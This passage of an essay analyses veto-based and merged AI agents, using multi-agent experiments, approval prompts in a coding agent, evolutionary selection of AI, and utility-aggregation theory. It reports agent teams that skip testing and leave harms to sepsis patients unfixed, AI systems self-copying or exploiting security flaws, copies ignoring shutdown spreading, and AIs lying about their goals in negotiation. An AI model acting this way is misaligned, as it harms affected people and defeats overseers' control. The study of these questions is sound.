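A delay of about 30% and very few deadlocks are small drawbacks, but they may be small because the agents seldom objected. Kaesberg and colleagues found them so agreeable that when they could approve as many answers as they liked, 59% of discussions ended without a winner, usually because the agents had approved nearly everything. When reviewing a finished answer, they were also less likely to challenge it if they had read the discussion that led to it. An agent may therefore check an action better if it hasn't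 seen the argument for it.

Some questions in the reading test have no answer in the text. On those, the agreement rules did better than voting, and stricter rules did better still. The agreement rules did worse on questions that had an answer. This is the same trade-off as in the checker example, since a rule that makes it harder to act helps when the right choice is to do nothing.

### Reviewers who approve the parts

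*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested vetoes over parts of a larger job. A project manager and eight coding agents, all running on the same model, built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

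Teams tended to choose less safety than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but there was little difference with two less capable models.

The researchers then added reviewers. A coder couldn't finish its part until a reviewer approved it, and the reviewer could send it back as often as necessary. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. None of these arrangements reliably brought the team back to the level of a single agent, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

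The best arrangement combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. In the sepsis task, this arrangement caught about 32 percentage points more of the cases than the ordinary team, averaged across five models. A single agent did 24 points better than the ordinary team. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same arrangement closed only part of the gap.

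Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they often didn't see how many patients it missed. When they did see a problem, they were less likely to fix it. Whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. On the news task, the same behaviour accounted for only 16%, which wasn't statistically significant.

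A veto over parts can therefore add delay and still miss a failure of the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a reviewer who could refuse to release the finished program. The safety lead had more power than such a reviewer, because it could repair the program as well as object to it.

### People who click "approve"

Most of the evidence on human vetoes comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask for the user's approval before taking many kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests and that 25% of interactive sessions started with them switched off.

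Users seem to give up the veto gradually. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article about an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. They were replacing a veto before the agent acts with the weaker power to stop it while it is working.

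This happened even though the users themselves would bear much of the harm from a bad command. That risk isn't enough to preserve a veto when each request takes attention and nearly all requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan contains more information than a single command and comes up less often, so a veto over plans may be worth keeping even when a veto over individual commands isn't.

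To test how much protection the requests provided, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less at stake than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects.

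An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. At their usual rate, they would have caught about 16, so people and software seem to have shared some blind spots. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have meant asking a person every time.

In August 2026, Anthropic made this checker the default for most individual users and small teams, and stopped charging them for the tokens it uses. The checker blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, and Claude then looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Among business customers who adopted the checker, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and the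 customers who chose the new mode may already have been more productive. Still, this is a real case of selection acting on a veto, because users and the developer both moved away from a slow human veto, and the developer replaced it with a fast automated one.

### The missing experiments

None of these studies compares a decisive agent with the kind of veto-based agent that matters most for competition, in which subagents want different things and nothing changes unless all of them agree. Unanimity is common in research on AI debates. In 20.6% of the work covered by the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), agents talked until they all gave the same answer. But a debate about a factual question has no status quo to protect, and no agent loses anything if another turns out to be right.

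*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) comes closer. In 24 situations where the agents' interests conflicted, majority rule led to a change in 15 and unanimity in only two, and both of those changes benefited everyone. Across the 18 games in the comparison, unanimity reduced what the paper calls harmful exclusion by 41.7 percentage points. This is the trade-off Buchanan and Tullock described, in which unanimity leads to far fewer decisions but much less harm to members who would have lost a majority vote.

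Some of the missed agreements were avoidable. In 60 later games under unanimity, adding counts to the displayed information led agents in 26 games to accept a mutual gain they otherwise missed. The reverse happened in one game. Better information may therefore reduce the number of mutual gains missed under a veto without weakening the veto.

In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), three parties voted on changes to a model they shared. Under majority voting, two parties passed an edit that didn't affect them but harmed the third. Unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct fix. A veto only protects a party that can recognise a threat to its interests. All three parties once approved a change that broke as many cases as it repaired, because one party's data didn't cover the cases that broke.

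*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), an exploratory study, compares a rule that accepts a proposal only if no module vetoes it with a rule that adds the modules' scores together. This comparison would be useful on a larger scale, but nobody seems to have run it on long commercial tasks while recording delays, missed gains and who suffered the losses. Preference gaps in a model's weights need a separate test, because the drawbacks of vetoes measured in teams don't apply to them.

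Any such experiment would also have to run long enough to include the rare disasters that vetoes are meant to prevent. Otherwise it would measure the veto's drawbacks but miss the main reason for having it.

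## Which level prevails when the levels disagree

A developer may want to keep a veto that its customers find annoying, or customers may want a veto that the agent's own parts would benefit from getting around. In such conflicts, the outcome depends largely on who or what controls copying, because a preference that never affects which agents get copied can't affect which ones become common. In 2026, several scientists and a philosopher argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about who controls the copying of AI systems.

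### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels began the exchange in April with a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. Breeders set the criteria for success and control reproduction, whereas in an ecosystem nobody does either, and whatever copies itself best in an open environment becomes common. Researchers have already built small, sealed-off ecosystems, such as Tierra, in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such systems have produced parasites that nobody designed.

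The three scientists expect breeding to become a less secure means of control. Farmers bred animals and crops for traits such as milk yield or size, which don't help a cow escape from the farm, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade that control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

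Boudry replied in a PNAS letter that AI is still domesticated, as he and Friederich had argued earlier. He gives the full argument in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he writes that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. He also rejects the suggestion that the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine is close to an ecosystem, because people set its tests.

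The most important part of the exchange for vetoes is about what happens after a model leaves its developer. Anyone can download the weights of some models, and templates for building agents are easy to copy and alter, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three scientists point out that a company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and markets for early release. Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, even if there are many of them. Medieval farmers produced their crop varieties through countless separate decisions, and he thinks a diversity of tastes makes it less likely that all AI will evolve into one selfish type.

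That answer works better for selfishness, which few people want in an AI, than for vetoes. Many people want a fast AI, and if thousands of independent breeders all prefer speed, their independence does not protect the veto. Removing a veto is also easier than restoring it. Someone who finds a reviewing model annoying can delete it from a template in minutes, and people who copy the edited template may never learn that it had a reviewer.

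Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stood by their warning in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026). They argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or spread by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour could lead to an ecosystem. They want regulation before the danger becomes obvious, because the worst outcomes include the collapse of human society.

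In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry repeats his earlier answer that dog breeders also judged by outward traits. He quotes Eric Drexler, who argues in *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects) that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Boudry argues that a deployed model has nothing at stake when it deceives someone, since its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. He also thinks precaution has a poor record, because opponents of nuclear power ignored the harm from the fossil fuels that people burned instead.

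This is true of a single running copy but less true of a product. If an agent's manner wins customers, honestly or not, its supplier will run more copies and may train the next model on what customers liked. People still make those decisions, so this is breeding by Boudry's definition. His account seems right for now, because people launch, train and distribute nearly all AI systems. But he also expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves.

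Vetoes would fare worse in an ecosystem than under breeding, because nobody could decide to keep them. A person's power to switch an agent off would be the most vulnerable, because copies that obeyed the command would stop running while copies that ignored it would keep multiplying.

Regulators would need a way to tell when a system is approaching that point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, propose asking "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check five things: whether an agent can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one copy to the next, whether these can change, whether revenue, a benchmark or something similar favours some versions, and whether the agent has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. A coding agent that edits its own instructions but can't start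 another copy lacks the first. Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, tools and settings. These records could show which version lost a veto.

### Copying the whole agent or only its parts

The level at which selection acts also depends on what people copy. The biologist Paul Rainey studies how separate organisms become parts of a new individual, as free-living cells did when they formed animals. He writes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that this requires the composite itself to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits as a whole. It isn't enough for the composite to last a long time, or for its parts to reproduce separately.

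Many successful systems don't meet this condition. A company can retrain its AI for years and keep every improvement, but if the system never has offspring, it has what Rainey calls "persistence without descent". Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce either. Rainey thinks AI could change this. If a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of deciding were all contained in portable software, someone could copy them to a new site and recruit new staff, and the new firm would resemble its parent.

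A single model with preference gaps meets the condition as soon as somebody copies its weights, but a team of models meets it only if people copy the team as a package. Teams with a reviewer then compete against teams without one, and a reviewer that helps its team succeed gets copied along with it. If engineers instead take a good coder from one team and a good planner from another, the reviewer gets copied only if they choose it on its own merits. A person who approves an agent's actions doesn't get copied, because every new customer supplies a different person and only the setting that makes the software ask for approval can be passed on.

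The composite doesn't need to reproduce on its own. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that an outside arrangement can supply the inheritance, and imagines a society in which every child receives an AI device containing algorithms from its parents' devices. People and devices would then form family lines, although no device copied itself. Similarly, a platform that distributed teams of models only as complete packages would let selection act on whole teams.

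Selection among whole teams wouldn't necessarily be good for their parts. The complex cells in plants and animals descend from a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that once the composite reproduces as a unit, its components lose much of their autonomy, whichever partner began the association. A veto is a form of autonomy, so selection among whole teams would preserve it only if teams with a veto left more copies than teams without one.

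### How vetoes can spread while every developer loses them

Developers compete with one another, and each developer's agents also compete for a place in its range. The Price equation separates the effects of these two contests. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies it to firms that use AI agents. For the share of agents that are veto-based, one can write it as

W × Δp = Cov(W_d, p_d) + E[Cov(w_i, p_i)]

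Here Δp is the change in the overall share of veto-based agents, and W is the average factor by which agents multiply. W_d is the growth factor of developer d's stock of agents, and p_d is the share of that stock that is veto-based. For an individual agent, w_i is the number of copies it leaves, and p_i is 1 if it is veto-based and 0 if it isn't. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. E is the average over developers, weighted by how many agents each has.

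The change in the share of veto-based agents has a between-developer part and a within-developer part. The between-developer part is positive if developers with more veto-based agents grow faster. The within-developer part is negative if decisive agents leave more copies than veto-based ones at a typical developer.

As an invented example, suppose developers A and B each run 100 agents, of which 80 are veto-based at A and 20 at B. Each round multiplies the number of decisive agents by 1.2 and leaves the number of veto-based agents unchanged. Because A is the more successful company, each round also multiplies its numbers of both types by 1.5.

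After one round, A has 120 veto-based agents and 36 decisive ones, while B has 20 veto-based and 96 decisive. The veto-based share has fallen from 80% to 76.9% at A and from 20% to 17.2% at B. Yet the veto-based share of all agents has risen from 50% to 51.5%, or 140 of 272.

The equation splits the rise into a between-developer part and a within-developer part. A's stock grew by a factor of 1.56 and B's by 1.16, so the average is 1.36. A is 0.2 above average in growth and 0.3 above average in its share of vetoes, and B is equally far below in both, so the between-developer covariance is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Dividing by the average growth of 1.36 gives +4.4 percentage points. Within the developers, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.5 − 1.8) = −0.048 at A and 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.032 at B. These average −0.04, and dividing by 1.36 gives −2.9 points. The two parts add up to a rise of about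 1.5 points.

The rise doesn't last:

| Round | A's share of all agents | Veto-based at A | Veto-based at B | Veto-based overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 76.9% | 17.2% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 12.6% | 53.2% |
| 6 | 86.0% | 57.3% | 7.7% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 95.8% | 39.2% | 3.9% | 37.8% |

The overall share of veto-based agents peaks in round 3. In round 4, competition between developers adds 3.3 points to that share and competition within developers removes 3.5. By round 11, the figures are +0.4 and −4.1. Competition between developers can help vetoes only while both developers run a substantial share of the agents, and by round 11 B runs very few. Competition within A continues, and it intensifies as A's agents approach an even mix of the two types, because both are then common.

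A's success also benefits its decisive agents. They multiply by 1.8 a round, faster than any other group in the example, so they eventually outnumber all the others. This would happen even if customers preferred A because of its vetoes, as long as the benefit went to A's whole range. A's lead would also shrink as its vetoes became rarer.

The calculation can't show why A succeeded. Harré chose this form of the equation because it uses only covariances and requires no assumptions about causes. The between-developer part would be +4.4 points whether A grew because customers trusted its vetoes or because it owned a bigger data centre. Testing whether vetoes help a developer would require comparing it with a similar developer that lacked them.

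### When the parts compete

A composite agent can also contain a population, if its subagents gain influence, lose it and leave copies. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built several such systems in *Economy of Minds*. All the agents in a population ran on the same language model, which the researchers never retrained, and differed only in their prompts and bids. Each agent had one prompt that determined when it should wake up and another that contained instructions for what to do.

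At every step, the agents that had woken up bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acted. It paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it and kept any reward from its own action. Between tasks, every agent paid rent. The system removed agents whose wealth had fallen below zero, then added altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones. Each newcomer bid slightly more than its strongest rival so that it would act at least once.

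Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and they act in that order. The planner pays 2 and receives 5 from the executor, the executor pays 5 and receives 8 from the checker, and the checker pays 8 and receives a reward of 10 for its approval. All three make a profit, although only the checker receives the reward directly.

Selection among the parts changed these systems a great deal. On a set of mathematics problems, the best population using Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent that could attempt each whole problem. The average across runs was only 43.9%, so the method could beat the single agent but didn't do so reliably. On financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5% and the single agent 45.0%. Turnover among the agents mattered more than the auctions did. The full system's average fell to 26.0% without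 corrected versions of failed agents and to 33.5% without copies of successful ones, but only to 48.0% without the auctions.

The researchers also tested whether a more powerful member would take over. They added a generalist with access to every financial research tool to a population of specialists that had one tool each. The generalist did not take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then dwindled to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each.

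None of these agents had a veto, since the winner of an auction acted without anyone's consent. A subagent whose job was to block bad actions would probably struggle under these rules. If it were needed in one task out of 100, it would have to earn 100 tasks' rent in that one task, and it would go bankrupt while waiting unless it began with large savings. In one of Qi and colleagues' chip-design runs, two new agents that summarised past attempts disappeared because they couldn't earn their rent.

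The payments could also work against a blocking subagent. Suppose the checker in the example above rejects the executor's first answer and approves its second. The checker now pays 8 twice and receives 5 from the executor and 10 as the reward, so it loses 1. The executor profits by 3 on each attempt, or 6 in all, twice what it would have earned by getting the answer right the first time. Other bids would give other results, but the payment rule doesn't reward an agent for preventing harm, so a designer who wanted blocking subagents to survive would have to pay them for it.

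By Rainey's condition, selection happened within each economy but did not act on the economy itself, because the researchers copied its members and never the economy as a whole. The reward, which people had designed, connected the members' interests to those of the whole. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes other machine learning methods that borrow the idea of group selection from biology and divide a population into groups. A developer could run many economies side by side and copy the whole of the most successful one, including its reviewers. Selection between economies would then oppose selection within them if rare disasters ruined the economies that had lost their reviewers.

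### What gives one level the upper hand

A developer's control over copying can outweigh a large disadvantage in growth. If A had refused from the start to copy its 20 decisive agents, 90% of all agents would have been veto-based after ten rounds instead of 38%, but A would have had about 4,600 agents instead of about 11,750. A developer can override the selection pressure among its own agents if it is willing to be smaller and can stay in business at that size. Once it has published its weights, however, it can't stop others from making copies.

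Such control also has to last, because inheritance is never perfect. Suppose A begins with 99 veto-based agents and a single copy that has lost its veto. At the same growth rates, the descendants of that copy will outnumber the others after 26 rounds. Even when decisive agents have no advantage, if 1% of veto-based agents lose their veto in each round, half the vetoes will be gone after 69 rounds. Vetoes that engineers have to add again to each new version are the most exposed to this kind of loss.

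Speed matters because a fast process can finish before a slow one begins. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* describes training methods in which each agent learns through many small steps and a copy of a strong agent only occasionally replaces a weak one. If the small steps gradually weaken a veto, little of it may remain by the time agents are compared. In the invented example, if A reviewed its range only every ten rounds, the veto-based share would fall from 80% to 39% before the first review. A slow level can compensate by making large changes, as Anthropic did when it changed the default form of approval in its coding agent for most individual users at once.

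Finally, selection between groups requires the groups to differ, and imitation across groups removes those differences. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models this with people who can do without AI, use it to complement their own work, or let it substitute for that work. Complementary use benefits the group but disadvantages the individual. The model varies how much people learn from their own group, from 0, where they can learn from anyone, to 1, where they learn only from fellow members. Complementary use spread only above about 0.9. Below that, substitution spread through the groups before their differences could have much effect.

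AI companies borrow heavily from one another, so they are probably well below that level for most traits. Even if vetoes would make a company more successful in the long run, its engineers might copy faster rivals and remove the vetoes before the benefit arrived. Rivals can't see preference gaps, so these may be an exception and differ between companies for longer.

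## Whether a composite would merge or split

John and David could escape their vetoes by replacing the committee with a single agent that serves them both, or by each taking half the pizza money and ordering alone. The case for merging rests largely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Why a merged agent adds up utilities

Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that the group as a whole does too. He also assumed that the group respects unanimity. If every member likes one gamble at least as much as another, so does the group, and if one of them likes it more, the group likes it more too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For two members, Alice and Bob,

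U = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the result with an example about fruit, which is easier to follow with numbers added. Alice and Bob each get one piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each scores a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. Alice scores an apple at 0.6, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob scores a strawberry at 0.8. The merged agent scores two bananas at 1 and two coconuts at 0. Suppose it also scores a banana for one member and a coconut for the other at 0.5, regardless of who gets the banana.

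These numbers determine how the merged agent must score the outcome in which Alice gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. Two gambles on a fair coin show why. In the first, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each member has an even chance of the nicer fruit in either gamble, so both are indifferent between the two, and the merged agent must be too.

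The first gamble is worth half the unknown score. If Bob is getting a coconut anyway, the merged agent has to share Alice's view that an apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana, so an apple for her is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second gamble is worth half of 0.3 plus half of 0.4, so the unknown score is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

The first gamble always treats Alice and Bob equally well, and the second always leaves one of them with a coconut. If the merged agent values the two gambles equally, it loses any concern for equality between Alice and Bob.

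The result holds approximately even when the group doesn't respect unanimity perfectly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if a group's utility function violates the unanimity conditions only by a bounded amount, it differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount. An approximate merger would therefore behave much like an exact one.

The theorem does not specify the weights, which can determine whether the merged agent gets stuck. If John and David merge with equal weights, the new agent scores sausage at 4, pepperoni at 2.5, anchovy at 2, mushroom at 1.5 and cheese at 0. It ranks the toppings in the same order as the decisive agent, which traded from mushroom to pepperoni while the committee was stuck. But if John's weight is 70%, mushroom scores 1.7 and anchovy 1.6. Unless this agent knows that it can later trade anchovy for pepperoni,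 it refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy and gets stuck as the committee did.

### Merging part of the way

Harsanyi's theorem describes what a merged agent looks like, but it doesn't show that a committee has to become one. It assumes that the group can rank every pair of options, which a veto-based agent can't do.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop the assumption that preferences are complete. The group then has a set of weighted sums, and it ranks one option above another only when every sum does. The group merges fully if the set contains just one weighting and returns to the unanimity rule if it contains every possible weighting, with many possibilities in between.

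Suppose John and David agree only that John's weight should be between 20% and 60%. Anchovy beats mushroom at every weight in that range, so they now accept the first swap. But anchovy beats pepperoni only when John's weight is below a third, so they still have no shared preference between those two and refuse the second swap. John ends up with anchovy, which he likes less than the mushroom he started with. A partial merger can therefore leave a member worse off than either a full merger with equal weights or no merger.

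### Who gets the cake

A weighted sum can also produce results that no member would have agreed to. Suppose Alice and Bob both care only about cake, and each values the tenth cake as much as the first. The merged agent gives every cake to whoever has the larger weight, even if the difference is slight. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give one of them everything. Alice and Bob might toss a coin to decide whom it serves, but an agent with a utility function can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results.

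Defenders of merging reply that this takes too little account of what linear utility means. Someone who values every cake equally is happy to risk getting none for a slightly better than even chance of getting twice as many. Suppose the agent has $120 a day for cakes. On half the days Alice's cakes cost $10 and Bob's cost $30, and on the other half the prices are reversed. If the agent splits the money equally, each member gets six cakes on a cheap day and two on an expensive one, an average of four. If it spends everything on whoever's cakes are cheaper that day, each gets 12 cakes on half the days and none on the others, an average of six. An agent that counted all cakes equally would spend the money this way, and both members should want it to.

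The problem also goes away if people value a second helping less than the first. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), half a cake is worth 20 to each person and a whole cake is worth 30. A merged agent then divides the cake equally as long as each member's weight is between a third and two-thirds.

Two other objections are harder to answer. First, somebody has to find out the members' utilities, and the members may lie. If Alice says that a whole cake is worth 90 to her and half is still worth 20, a merged agent with equal weights gives her the whole cake, because 90 is more than the total of 40 from sharing. Second, members who lose from the deal want to back out. In the example with changing prices, if Bob learned that his cakes would be expensive from now on, he would get nothing more from the deal and would leave if he could.

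### Rules instead of a shared objective

Alternatively, the members can agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly. For example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. If Alice doesn't know Bob's tastes, she protects herself by cutting pieces she values equally, and Bob takes the one he prefers. Neither has to report a utility or trust the other's report.

Other procedures give each subagent sole charge of one kind of decision, pick a subagent at random to decide, or let the subagents vote. They can also handle problems nobody foresaw during the bargaining, because they specify who decides rather than what to decide. The subagents can still vote on a surprising new offer, while a weighted sum with badly chosen weights may produce a terrible outcome for one subagent in a situation that subagent never considered.

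The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in his essay *Coalitional agency*, imagines an intelligent agent as a coalition of this sort. He treats the agent's goals as subagents with a sense of self-preservation, which bargain with a further goal of making the agent's goals simpler and more systematic. An early goal can lock in influence and keep it after other parts of the agent have become much more intelligent. Ngo considers the idea speculative and admits it is unclear what would make old bargains binding without outside enforcement. He suggests that an agent might keep its predecessors' promises so that its successors will keep its own. He also worries that unless each subagent has a clearly limited role, consulting many of them about every decision could make the agent dysfunctional, much as organisations decay.

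Defenders of merging object to all such procedures on grounds of efficiency. If some other arrangement would be better for every member, the members should adopt it. When no such improvement remains, the outcome is Pareto optimal, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. The members might have to toss a coin to choose among equally good policies, but they would end up with an ordinary decisive agent.

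This argument is sound if the members can create any agent they like. If they can't, they may have to accept some waste. For example, a couple who divide their decisions between them will sometimes make choices that don't fit together. They could avoid this by letting one partner decide everything, on condition that he gives proper weight to what the other wants. Most people would refuse, because nothing makes him keep to the condition. Members who can't trust each other can still use a veto or a vote, though it is less efficient.

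### Building a successor together

Unlike couples, software agents may be able to enforce the condition. Two AI systems could build a third one together, each watching the other to make sure the new system runs the code they agreed on. They would then transfer everything they own to it and shut down, so neither could back out afterwards.

Two AIs can make a coin toss binding by tossing first and then building a successor that serves the winner. Suppose one AI wants at least 60% of a stock of metal turned into paper clips, the other wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither gets anything from a smaller share. If they join forces, they have a 95% chance of success if they make clips, or 90% if they make staples. A successor that gave both goals equal weight would always make clips, so the AI that wants staples would refuse to merge. A fair coin toss would give that AI a 45% chance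 of success, so it should accept the toss if its chances in a fight are lower. A weaker AI might accept a coin weighted against it.

The method works best if each AI keeps its utility function in a separate piece of code that the other can read and copy into the successor. Today's models are neural networks, and nobody knows how to find a utility function in one. Inspecting the code also wouldn't fully prevent lying. An AI could falsely say it would be furious without its share, rewrite itself to make this true, then pass the inspection and get a better deal. The other side could examine how the AI was trained to find out what it wanted before the negotiations began. It is unclear whether that would work, because a more intelligent AI may be better both at hiding its own goals and at detecting those of others.

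If merging brings large advantages, agents with simple, readable goals will find partners more easily than agents with complicated ones. That would pressure the others to simplify their goals, perhaps before they understood what they were giving up. A veto-based agent would face this pressure too, since a potential partner would have to satisfy every one of its subagents.

### When members disagree about the facts

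Harsanyi's result holds when the members agree about probabilities, but Danan and colleagues cite a long line of work showing that it generally fails when they disagree. Critch and Russell derive the result that replaces it in that case.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27.

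Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must multiply each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to what the agent observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she is 90% sure the cake is red while he is 90% sure it isn't, a red cake shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets all of it. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would have shifted to 6 to 4, and the robot would still have cut the cake in half.

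The same arithmetic applies to the coin bets between Ann, who knew the coin was fair, and Bob, who thought it landed heads 60% of the time. If they had merged with equal weights, Bob's weight would have dropped to about 11.5% after 50 heads and 50 tails. Subagents therefore keep competing after they merge, and influence within the new agent goes to whichever of them predicts best.

Merging could be dangerous for a subagent whose job is to be careful, because it loses weight when its forecasts do worse than the others'. Suppose one subagent thinks each action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, another thinks the chance is 0.1%, and they merge with equal weights. After 500 actions without a disaster, the cautious subagent's weight is down to about 1%. If a disaster then happens, its weight recovers only to about 10%. The merged agent may be right to trust the cautious subagent's forecasts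 less, but it also gives less weight to what that subagent wants, even if nobody else was looking after the people it cared about. A veto would have kept its full force however many of the subagent's forecasts were wrong.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a longer version of the paper, lists what the theorem leaves out. The theorem assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them, and it doesn't prevent misreporting. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, because a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob can satisfy it. Bob would reject that policy if he could do better on his own, so what each member could get without a deal limits the weights that both will accept.

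### Multiplying instead of adding

Agents can merge in a way that protects each member without giving anyone a veto. Scott Garrabrant, whose work on "geometric rationality" influenced *Coalitional agency*, rejects one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem and combines utilities by geometric averaging. With two equally weighted members, the composite chooses the option with the highest product of their expected utilities. Economists call this rule the Nash bargaining solution. It measures each member's utility from a zero point, usually what that member would get without a deal.

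If Alice and Bob value cake linearly and would otherwise get none, the product of their expected gains is highest when they share the cake equally and zero when one of them gets it all. If the cake can't be cut, a coin toss gives each of them an expected half, for a product of a quarter, so this agent prefers the toss to giving the cake to either of them with certainty.

The protection is weaker than a veto, and how much weaker depends on the zero point. With cheese as the zero point, the product of John's and David's utilities is 2 for mushroom and 3 for anchovy, so the agent swaps mushroom for anchovy even though John prefers mushroom. It would still reject a pizza that John liked no better than cheese if it could have one that both men liked more than cheese. If mushroom is the zero point, anchovy leaves John below zero and the rule excludes it, much as his veto would.

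Garrabrant's rule violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers B to A should still prefer B when there is some chance that it will get C instead of whichever it chose. In the table's invented example, C is a windfall for Bob.

| Choice | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Even chance of C (1 for Alice, 9 for Bob), otherwise A | 2 | 5 | 10 |
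| Even chance of C, otherwise B | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In a straight choice between A and B, the agent prefers B. If Bob might get a windfall, the agent plans to make up for that chance by choosing A if the windfall doesn't come. An outsider could wait until the windfall had failed to arrive, then offer to switch the agent to B for a small fee. To avoid losing money this way, the agent would have to stick to its plan because of a windfall that could have happened but didn't. Gustafsson would object, since he thinks only the remaining options should count. But an agent that can follow Thornley's rule about past options could probably follow a rule to stick to its plan too.

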